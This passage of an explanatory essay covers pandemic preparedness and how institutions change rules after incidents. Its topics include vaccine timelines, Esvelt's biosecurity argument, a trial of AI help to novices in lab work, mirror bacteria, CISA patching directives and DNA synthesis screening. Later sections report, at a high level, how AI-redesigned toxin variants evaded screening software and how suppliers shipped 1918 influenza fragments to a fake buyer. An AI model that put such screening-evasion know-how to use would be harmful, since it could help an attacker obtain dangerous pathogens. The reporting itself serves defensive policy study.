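CEPI funded the work, though Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it. A bigger reservation is that they assume in their model that a vaccine ready by day 100 would have worked as well as the real ones did, and that factories could have produced it on the same schedule, only earlier. The virus might also have evolved differently in a population with more immunity. And the estimate is for COVID-19, a disease for which good vaccines proved possible, whereas there is still no vaccine against HIV after four decades of research.

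### The state of the mission in 2026

In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, the body that tracks the mission, judged that the 100-day target "is not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, most steeply for treatments. Many candidates remain stuck in early development. The Secretariat also thinks the arrangements for activating a rapid response have not been tested enough.

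The United States made several of the largest cuts. It closed a network of centres for antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, which funded improved COVID-19 vaccines. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways, such as COVID-19 and flu. They do prevent severe illness better than infection, but preventing severe illness saves most of the lives in a pandemic, and mRNA is among the fastest vaccine platforms to adapt.

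The cuts did not end mRNA development, and a few late-stage projects could continue. But platforms are useful in an emergency only if companies keep the factories and staff, and the Secretariat notes that progress on them depends on public money from the United States and Europe. CEPI's Rachael Bonawitz explains in Swissinfo's *Ebola vaccine* that developers have no reliable market because outbreaks are rare and sporadic. Software companies patch their products partly to keep their customers, but a vaccine against a disease that nobody has yet may have no customers.

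### A live test in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

In May 2026 health authorities declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The outbreak is a good test of the mission, because there was no approved vaccine and CEPI had spent years preparing for such an event. It is a poor model of an engineered pandemic, however, because it is natural and Bundibugyo spreads through bodily fluids rather than through the air.

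The early stages went quickly. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the emergency declaration came 12 days after WHO received the first reports, compared with 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India then took only 14 days to make enough active ingredient for the first trials of an Oxford University vaccine. Oxford had built the vaccine on the platform behind the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, which is the kind of reuse expected from the comparison with patches. The first volunteers received an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in West Africa.

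| Date in 2026 | Days since the declaration | Stage of the vaccines | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 87 | First safety trials under way | 4,449 |
| 25 August | 100 | No approved vaccine | |
| 13 September | 119 | No approved vaccine | More than 7,200 |
| 30 November | 197 | First vaccine designed for this virus enters efficacy testing | More than 12,100 |

The case numbers come from Swissinfo and from CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) and *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By the end of November, nearly 6,000 people had died. Ervebo, an existing Ebola vaccine, had been in the same trial since October, in case it also protects against Bundibugyo ebolavirus. WHO expects results in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research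 Advances*.

Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, blame the later stages for the delay. In August they said CEPI needed another $128 million to keep the programme on schedule, and that without faster funding the efficacy trials would face life-threatening delays. CEPI gains from such an appeal, but the dates support them, since design and manufacture for the first trials took weeks and efficacy testing began months later. Some funders have tried to save time by committing money before the results are in. Gavi has committed to buying up to 1.5 million doses of the Oxford vaccine if it works, according to allAfrica's *Africa Seeks Greater Control Over Vaccine Production and Security* (2026).

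An approved vaccine would still have to reach the right people. The trial uses ring vaccination, in which health workers find and vaccinate each patient's contacts. They will miss any contact they don't know about, just as a company cannot patch a router it has forgotten. WFTV's *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes new cases among people nobody was monitoring, as well as violence against health workers.

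### Slowing the spread

Response time has a different cost in an epidemic from its cost in most software attacks, because each victim can produce more victims. If an outbreak starts with *C*₀ cases and doubles every *d* days, the number of cases after *T* days is

*C*(*T*) = *C*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*)

This formula ignores the slowdown that comes as the pathogen runs out of people to infect, so it is reliable only while most people are still susceptible. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases grows as follows.

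| Doubling time | Cases on day 50 | Cases on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 102,400 | About 105 million |
| 10 days | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| 20 days | About 570 | 3,200 |

Cases multiply about a million-fold in 100 days if they double every five days, but only about a thousand-fold if they double every ten. The increase depends only on the ratio of elapsed time to doubling time, so halving the speed of spread limits cases as much as having the vaccine in 50 days instead of 100. Slower spread also helps during the months of manufacture and delivery that follow.

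Early detection gives responders a fixed number of extra days. If doctors notice an outbreak at 10 cases instead of 100, they gain the time it takes cases to double 3.3 times, which is 17 days if cases double every five days and 33 days if they double every ten. An attacker who started an outbreak in ten places at once would take away the same amount of time.

The Bundibugyo figures give a rough example of slower spread. The doubling time for cases was about 46 days from mid-August to mid-September, and about 104 days from then until the end of November. At the earlier rate, the total would have reached about 23,000 by 30 November instead of 12,100. Isolation of patients, safer burials and more cautious behaviour may explain the difference, though health workers may also have missed a larger share of cases. A vaccine designed for the virus can't explain it, because the efficacy trial of the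 first one had only just begun.

### Esvelt's argument

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that vaccines will come too late to stop a deliberate pandemic. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, rests this conclusion on five premises:

1. A single new virus can cause a pandemic that governments fail to contain, as COVID-19 demonstrated.
2. Nobody has yet publicly identified a virus that would credibly start a new pandemic, but some well-meaning research programmes aim to find such viruses and publish them.
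3. After publication, thousands of trained people would be able to produce one.
4. A few of those people may want to cause mass death, and the threat of punishment will not deter them.
5. A deliberate release in several places would spread faster than anyone could test, make and distribute a vaccine.

Few people would now dispute the first premise. The second described the world in 2022 and could become false at any time, which is why Esvelt wants governments to stop funding the search. Supporters of the search hope it will help the world prepare for natural outbreaks. Esvelt replies that the great majority of animal viruses will never spread to people, so publishing a list of the dangerous ones would mostly help attackers.

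The third premise depends on how much laboratory skill people can learn from written instructions. Esvelt estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already have enough skill. He infers this from the number of degrees awarded and from how quickly other techniques have spread from leading laboratories to students. This evidence does not show how many of the 30,000 would succeed in secret and without colleagues to correct their mistakes.

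The fourth premise requires someone with both the skill and the intent to attack. If, purely as an illustration, 30,000 people could carry out such an attack and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 3% a year, or 26% over ten years. If each person's chance were one in a hundred million, the chance over ten years would be about 0.3%. No one knows which figure is nearer the truth, and there are too few known cases to tell. Esvelt does not consider catastrophe especially likely, but he argues that even a small chance is too much to accept, as with a large nuclear war.

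The growth arithmetic supports the fifth premise for a fast-spreading virus. Esvelt also cites the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of being sequenced in November 2021. Omicron is an imperfect guide, because it spread when many people had tired of restrictions and were less afraid of the disease. People facing a far deadlier virus would probably stay at home, which would slow its spread and give vaccine developers more time. They would probably also stop going to work at power stations, water plants and hospitals, and Esvelt worries most about these services breaking down.

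He adds that a capable attacker could choose or alter a pathogen to evade medicines that are already public, so a known vaccine is less dependable against an attack than against a natural outbreak. He still supports faster vaccines, but also recommends that governments delay the spread of dangerous knowledge and materials, for instance with a treaty against the riskiest experiments and screening of orders for synthetic genes. He also wants them to detect any new outbreak early and defend people with measures that prevent infection by almost any pathogen.

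### Protection that does not wait for a diagnosis

The last of these is hardening, the biological counterpart of a firewall, which can help even if it prevents only some infections. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases, each infected person infects two others, and each round of infection takes five days. After 100 days, the outbreak would reach 105 million cases. If cleaner air prevented 30% of infections, each person would infect 1.4 others, and the outbreak would reach about 84,000 cases in the same time. If it prevented half of infections, the outbreak would stop growing. A more contagious pathogen would need more protection. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, preventing half of infections would still leave each person infecting five.

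Esvelt proposes four measures, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Protective equipment.** Esvelt wants every essential worker to have a respirator that works against any airborne pathogen. Food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing employ just over 10% of the US population, so a country could keep these services running without protecting everybody. Powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask, already exist. Esvelt estimates that a person in a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units, and that a good respirator would reduce that to between one and six. The version he has in mind, which did not exist in 2022, would also have to be comfortable enough for a full working day and still work if the wearer put it on badly. Workers would have to trust it enough to come to work. He put the cost of a stockpile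 at less than $300 per person, which is cheap compared with a pandemic, but the figure is uncertain because nobody had made the product.

**Cleaner air.** Ventilation and filters protect people without needing their cooperation. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour when the system is running, and Esvelt notes that passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 on planes than in other indoor places. Matching that standard in ordinary buildings is expensive and often noisy. He expects ordinary ventilation to reduce transmission only modestly, but the arithmetic above suggests that a modest reduction in every building would be well worthwhile.

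**Far-UVC light.** Conventional ultraviolet lamps kill germs but can injure skin and eyes, so installers point them at the ceiling. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, between about 200 and 230 nanometres, and hardly penetrates the outer layer of the skin or the eye. Laboratory tests leave little doubt that it kills germs in air and on surfaces. Animal studies and a few tests on volunteers had found no serious harm, but with so few studies, two expert bodies set very different limits for daily exposure. For light at 222 nanometres, the American limit for skin was about 20 times the international one.

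Under the stricter limit, Esvelt estimates that the lamps would remove about 80% of airborne germs within five minutes but would do almost nothing about the larger droplets that pass between two people in conversation within a second. Even under the more generous limit, the lamps would remove only about 5% of those droplets.

In 2022 nobody had measured how much the lamps reduce infections among people, and Esvelt called for trials. A randomised trial of a related technology, conventional germicidal lamps, gives reason for caution. Published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, it found that lamps in the shared areas of Australian care homes produced no statistically clear fall in respiratory infections on the main measure. Residents also meet in their bedrooms, which had no lamps, so the trial does not rule out a benefit from wider coverage.

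Esvelt hopes employers will pay for the lamps to reduce sick leave. He cites an estimate that common infections cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. At the prices he gives, lamps for 100 square metres cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if ten people work there. The lamps would therefore have to prevent at least half of all losses from infection to pay for themselves, which is unlikely because people also catch diseases at home and on trains. Lamps would have to become much cheaper to make commercial sense, and in 2022 the efficiency of the most promising type still had to improve at least fifty-fold.

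**Early-warning sequencing.** Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample instead of testing for known diseases. A sequence that keeps growing exponentially, or appears at several sites, may belong to a new pathogen, even one that has not yet made anyone visibly ill. Esvelt estimated that the United States could monitor all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at airports might cost as little as tens of millions. But a rare pathogen contributes very little of the material in a sample, so many people may be infected before it stands out. Esvelt thinks a network of sites could detect a pattern sooner than a single site.

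Sequencing prevents infections only if somebody acts on the warning, for example by handing out respirators or asking people to stay apart. Esvelt co-founded an organisation that develops such systems, so he has an interest in their success, although he is open about what remains untested. His claim that the measures together could make a society "virtually immune" to biological catastrophe goes well beyond the evidence for any of them. The case for funding the missing trials is much stronger, since cleaner air would reduce ordinary illness even if no attack ever came.

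### How difficult an attack is

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about an apocalypse, is the best-known evidence that biological attacks are hard. It had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and its own laboratories. Seiichi Endo, a virologist with graduate training, led its biological programme, which began in 1990. The cult attempted several biological attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone. It did far more harm with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which killed 13 people and injured thousands on the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

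Some read this history as showing that money, time and a trained scientist were not enough in the early 1990s, and that technical work is difficult for a secretive group whose members cannot easily seek advice. Esvelt uses Endo to show that people with both scientific training and the will to commit mass murder exist, and argues that someone with Endo's background would now find the technical part much easier. Both readings can be right, because the group's failure becomes less reassuring as knowledge spreads if the cause was a lack of knowledge, but not if it was poor management or an unreliable workforce.

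AI might supply some of the missing knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stood in for dual-use laboratory work. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

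Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily have produced this difference. The participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

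So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the main sequence, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Novices did worse than the organisers had planned for (success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it) and worse than outside forecasters had expected (12% and 27%).

In some ways the trial made the work easier than an attack would. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials or keep anything secret, and worked on separate tasks instead of one complete project. But a determined attacker would have more than eight weeks and might have scientific training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can make better use of AI because they recognise its mistakes. Their result is therefore reassuring about novices in 2025, but provides little evidence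 about the trained people in Esvelt's third premise.

The developers' own statements sound more worrying. In 2025, developers released several models with extra safeguards, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help someone make biological weapons. Participants in the trial had access to both models, though to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and gained no clear advantage on the main measure. These findings are compatible because a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that it exists, and its tests mostly measure how well a model answers questions, not whether a beginner can act on the answers.

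Both companies kept the precautions on stronger models in 2026. In February OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology, its label for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under the same level of protection as Opus 4. These classifications are precautionary, so they don't establish how much help the models give. The trial's result for mid-2025 models cannot be assumed to hold for models that are better at finding errors and guiding long projects, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

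### Mirror bacteria

For most pathogens, it is at least reasonable to hope for an eventual vaccine or drug. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Esvelt, warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that they expected no adequate remedy for mirror bacteria. These bacteria do not exist, and no one yet knows how to build them.

Many of the molecules of life can occur in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. In all known organisms, proteins are "left-handed" and DNA is "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so some scientists fear that mirror bacteria would escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not attack them either.

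A drug might save some human patients, but it would not remove the bacteria from soil and oceans. The comparison with a software patch fails because nobody could deliver a treatment, however well designed, to every susceptible wild animal and plant. Respirators and filtered air might protect people for a time, but they would not protect crops.

The prediction is uncertain. Mirror bacteria might grow poorly in nature because much of the available food would have the wrong handedness for them, although the scientists pointed out that some nutrients have no handedness. An experiment to settle the matter could itself cause the disaster. The scientists thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

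That leaves time for prevention, which would sacrifice little because a complete mirror bacterium promises few benefits that scientists could not get in other ways. Some of the 38 scientists had worked towards making mirror cells and changed their minds. The group recommended that research institutions forbid attempts to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for them, unless strong evidence of safety emerges. Research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, would continue.

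## How institutions change their rules after incidents

The proposed ban on mirror bacteria would come before any accident or attack, but governments more often change their rules after one. An institutional correction is a lasting change in rules, public bodies or legal duties after an incident, whereas a repair closes one flaw. An NHS trust that installed Microsoft's March 2017 patch repaired the flaw behind WannaCry. A law letting NHS Digital compel trusts to install patches would have been an institutional correction, because it would also have applied to later flaws.

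A new rule, like a patch, has no effect until it reaches the people it is meant for. A parliament may pass a law within months of an incident, but laboratories or companies may not have to obey it for another year. The rule may also cover only the method the last attacker used.

### The Morris worm and the first emergency team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the internet, which linked about 60,000 computers at the time. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 of them. The worm repeatedly copied itself onto the same machines until they were too slow to use, though it destroyed no files.

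Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analysed the worm and wrote repairs within a day or so, but distributing them was harder. Many administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them, so they could not receive the emails explaining the repairs. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous message on how to stop the worm, but the overloaded network delivered it too late to help.

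Later that month the US military agency DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff took reports of flaws and attacks, passed them to software makers and published warnings. DARPA could act quickly because it needed only its own money and a willing university. Prosecutors also used an existing law, a 1986 computer crime act, and a jury convicted Morris under it in 1990.

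The centre gave administrators someone to call, but it could not make anyone install patches or write safer software. One of the worm's methods relied on a common type of memory error. The Code Red worm of 2001 and the Slammer worm of 2003 exploited errors of the same type, and Microsoft had already issued patches for both.

### CISA's directives of 2019, 2021 and 2026

Unlike the CERT Coordination Center, CISA can give US civilian agencies compulsory orders, called binding operational directives. These do not apply to private companies or national security systems.

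In April 2019 CISA gave agencies 15 days to repair critical flaws in internet-facing systems, and 30 days for flaws at the next level of severity. A flaw's severity is a poor guide to whether attackers will exploit it, so in November 2021 CISA created a list of known exploited vulnerabilities and tied the deadlines to that list. Agencies generally had two weeks to repair recent flaws and six months for older ones. They had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that the directive did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines.

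The directive of 10 June 2026, BOD 26-04, replaced both. No single incident prompted it. CISA pointed to AI and to Verizon's figures on slow patching, and the order came a week after President Trump signed an executive order on AI. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four yes-or-no criteria:

- whether outsiders can reach the system
- whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities
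- whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack
- whether a successful attacker gains total control or only partial control.

CISA publishes the answers to the last three criteria for every catalogued flaw, so an agency has to work out only the first. The four criteria give 16 combinations, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for this work, sorts into five levels.

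| Type of flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| On CISA's list and gives total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Not on the list, but exposed, automatable and gives total control | 3 days |
| Most other flaws on the list, and some high-risk flaws that are not | 14 days |
| Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an internal system | 60 days |
| Meets none of the criteria | Next system upgrade |

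Tenable describes the rule in the first row as covering every system, while MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* describes it as covering publicly exposed ones.

The directive reduces some of agencies' patching work while adding to the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day category, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Even 1% can be a lot of work, since at that rate an agency with 100,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would have to repair 1,000 of them in three days.

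Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Beardsley seems to have been right about the frequency. CISA set at least four such deadlines in the eight weeks from mid-September 2026, for flaws in Cisco's identity software, Ivanti's remote-access devices, the programming language PHP and OpenSSH.

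The three-day deadline starts when CISA lists a flaw, which can be days after the patch is released. PHP's developers released their patch on 21 October, and CISA urged everyone to install it at once, but it did not add the flaws to its list until 26 October. The compulsory deadline therefore fell on 29 October, eight days after the patch. Attackers started much sooner. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours of it. Most apparently failed. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by 23 October.

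One security engineer told ITPro that agencies could meet the PHP deadline "with the right resources", but that old, unsupported versions would be the main difficulty. PHP is also built into many other products, so agencies first had to find it and then coordinate with contractors.

A patching deadline could not solve the problem Ivanti's customers faced in early October, when the security company Volexity saw attackers combine three flaws to break into a fully patched device. SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* reports that Ivanti had fixed only two of these flaws when CISA set its deadline of 16 October. Wiley Rein had pointed out in June that the directive's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or attacks that begin before CISA lists the flaw. The compulsory check for intruders helps with the second problem because it can uncover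 a break-in that the patch came too late to prevent.

Rushing out updates can also cause failures. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) warns administrators not to skip testing, however many patches arrive. In November, a fault in a Microsoft update took Microsoft 365 down for about 80% of its customers. Microsoft had introduced the fault in July, but its tests missed it because it appeared only under heavier loads.

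The directive gave agencies until 7 December 2026 to meet all its deadlines, so there is no record yet of how many can. It has already affected some companies. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, had planned to make stricter rules on flaws compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until 2028. It dropped that timetable because monthly scans for flaws would no longer be enough under the directive.

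### Controls on dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes. He claimed to represent a laboratory. The supplier shipped the vials, became suspicious when he rang to ask where they were, and alerted the authorities. Police recovered the vials, but owning plague bacteria was not a crime, and prosecutors could convict Harris only of fraud in placing the order.

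Congress responded in April 1996 with a clause in an anti-terrorism act that dealt mostly with other matters and was driven by the Oklahoma City bombing. From April 1997, laboratories that sent or received any pathogen on a government list had to register and document each transfer. This closed the route Harris had used. Laboratories that already held a listed pathogen but did not send or receive any still did not have to report it.

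In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Because the 1996 act covered only transfers, investigators had no complete register of laboratories that held anthrax.

The Patriot Act became law 38 days after the first anthrax letters were postmarked in 2001, though Congress was already preparing it in response to the attacks of 11 September. The act made it a crime to possess listed pathogens without a legitimate purpose. A second act, in June 2002, required every laboratory that held these pathogens to register and the government to vet everyone with access to them. The detailed rules began to apply in February 2003, nearly 17 months after the first letters.

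These rules might not have stopped the attack. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who had died before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted employee of a registered laboratory. It was 2012 before the government issued rules requiring laboratories to keep assessing whether staff who work with the most dangerous pathogens are suitable.

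The controls also made defensive research more expensive. Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two acts, and estimated in 2010 that the cost per published paper had risen two- to five-fold. Research still grew overall because the government was spending far more on it.

### What gene synthesis companies check

Registers of laboratories control who holds a pathogen, but they do less to stop someone from making one from DNA. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for ordinary research, from sequences that customers send as text. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, considers these orders the most promising place to intervene because a company can see both who the customer is and what they want. It counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security.

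Screening software compares each order with a database of genetic sequences. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, the software flags the order if the closest match is a known sequence of concern, such as a gene from a regulated pathogen, and otherwise clears it. Companies also check the customer's identity and purpose. The software produces false alarms because dangerous organisms have many harmless genes. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test of BLAST, the leading tool for comparing sequences, in which on average 34% of results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a pathogen or toxin. Companies must pay staff to sort these out while legitimate customers wait. More seriously, the software can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything in the database.

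*The Guardian* exposed the lack of checks on DNA orders before any attacker is known to have exploited it. In June 2006 the newspaper ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA, which it had altered to make harmless, from a British company and received it at a private address. The company had not realised what it was selling.

Two industry groups published screening standards in late 2009, more than three years after the newspaper's order, and the US government issued guidance in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary and covered only longer pieces of DNA, so it would probably not have caught that order. In 2023 the government revised it to include shorter pieces and the makers of machines that laboratories use to produce their own DNA. Laboratories with these machines can bypass the suppliers who would normally screen their orders. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed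 Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that a 2023 executive order encouraged machine makers to screen their customers as DNA suppliers do.

That order also led to the first US screening rule with real leverage. Under a framework that the White House published in April 2024, researchers with federal grants were due to buy only from suppliers that screened, starting in late April 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order. On 5 May 2025 he signed another, meant to strengthen screening, which suspended the existing rule and told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and add ways of enforcing it. The deadline of 3 August passed without a replacement.

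The United States appears to have ended 2026 without a law requiring every supplier to screen. A 2023 bill to create one did not pass. The 2024 framework covered only purchases made with federal money, so even in full force it would have left private buyers free to choose a supplier that did not screen. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules, which needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

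Voluntary screening leaves large gaps. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, a 2026 policy paper, cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genetic sequence to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The 38 included 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members account for roughly 80% of the market and promise to screen orders, and 12 of those 13 shipped. A check on the customer should have raised doubts even where the screening software did not. Kevin Esvelt, who has long campaigned for compulsory screening, oversaw the test. Making a live virus from the pieces would still have required considerable skill, so the test is evidence about screening, not about how easy an attack would be.

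### A ten-month repair to the screening software

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI protein design tools could alter a known toxin enough to get it past biosecurity screening software. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how this concern grew into a project he led. The resulting study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, with his colleague Bruce Wittmann as first author.

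Researchers used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, an NPR report. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would be harmful.

Descriptions of the original failure vary in tone. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues write in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, that not all the tools could detect the variants reliably. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* is more alarming, reporting that most of the redesigned toxins might have evaded screening. Both can be true, because the tools differed and a dangerous order only has to get past the tool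 its supplier uses.

Of the 75,000 variants, computer models rated some as most likely to work like the original protein. After the repair, the tools detected an average of 97% of these and missed about 3%. The figure depends on the computer models, since a variant they wrongly classified as harmless would not count as a miss.

Microsoft says the work took ten months, from the first tests to a repair that suppliers around the world received. The researchers kept the problem secret until then, as software makers often do with a flaw while they prepare a patch. They could move quickly because several of them worked for companies that sell either DNA or screening software. This also meant that the people who judged the repair had helped build it.

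Particle News' *Microsoft-led study exposes AI biosecurity gap* reports that three of the four software providers deployed updates. The research team's follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, describes all four tools as recently patched, so the fourth provider may have updated its tool later. The study tested whether the tools could still recognise the redesigned proteins when the DNA came in short fragments. Two did so robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

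Publishing the full data would have given attackers a list of designs to try. The researchers therefore withheld part of the data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, decides who may see this material and grants different levels of access depending on how sensitive it is. This arrangement is a small change in institutional rules because it can outlast the flaw and serve later studies. The update addresses only this flaw, and it protects only the orders that a supplier chooses to screen.

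It also covers only redesigned versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. One expert who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre thought it would be a significant challenge to predict which entirely new proteins might be harmful.

### The Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 prompted a much larger correction, which is still unfinished. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences from the countries where outbreaks start, but those countries had no guaranteed share of the vaccines that companies developed using those samples and sequences.

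WHO's member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2. The first vaccine took about a sixth of that time to reach authorisation. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it will bind only countries that ratify it, and none can do so yet.

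The obstacle is an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, which countries need before they can sign and ratify the agreement, as a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) confirms. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output of vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators left the details to the annex. They had planned to finish it by the May 2026 World Health Assembly, but failed and asked for up to another year.

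Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to access genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries fear that nobody could then trace who had used their data, so they would share it without any guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. Anonymous access would also make it harder to find out who had been studying a dangerous pathogen.

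Some of the delay is deliberate. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that a few delegations at the September round said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. A hurried deal could lock in bad terms for decades, but if a pandemic starts before countries reach an agreement, there will be no agreed terms for sharing vaccines.

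The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with what the negotiators called significant progress. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more sessions, in January, February and March. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left WHO and stayed out of the negotiations.

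Governments found it easier to amend rules they already had. In June 2024 they added a formal "pandemic emergency" alert to the International Health Regulations, a treaty on reporting outbreaks, with effect from September 2025. The changes may bring the next warning sooner, but they do not settle who gets the vaccines.

### Delays compared

The delays below run from the incident and are rounded. CISA's directives are missing because no single incident started the clock.

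| Incident | Correction | Time to adoption | Time until it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | CERT Coordination Center | Under 1 month | Under 1 month |
| Harris's plague order, May 1995 | Registration of pathogen transfers | 11 months | 23 months |
| Anthrax letters, September 2001 | Crime of possession without a legitimate purpose | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Anthrax letters, September 2001 | Registration of laboratories and vetting of staff | 9 months | 17 months |
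| *The Guardian*'s smallpox order, June 2006 | Voluntary US guidance on screening | 4 years 4 months | No binding duty |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months | Not in force; over 7 years at the earliest |

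## The argument that small incidents teach defenders in time

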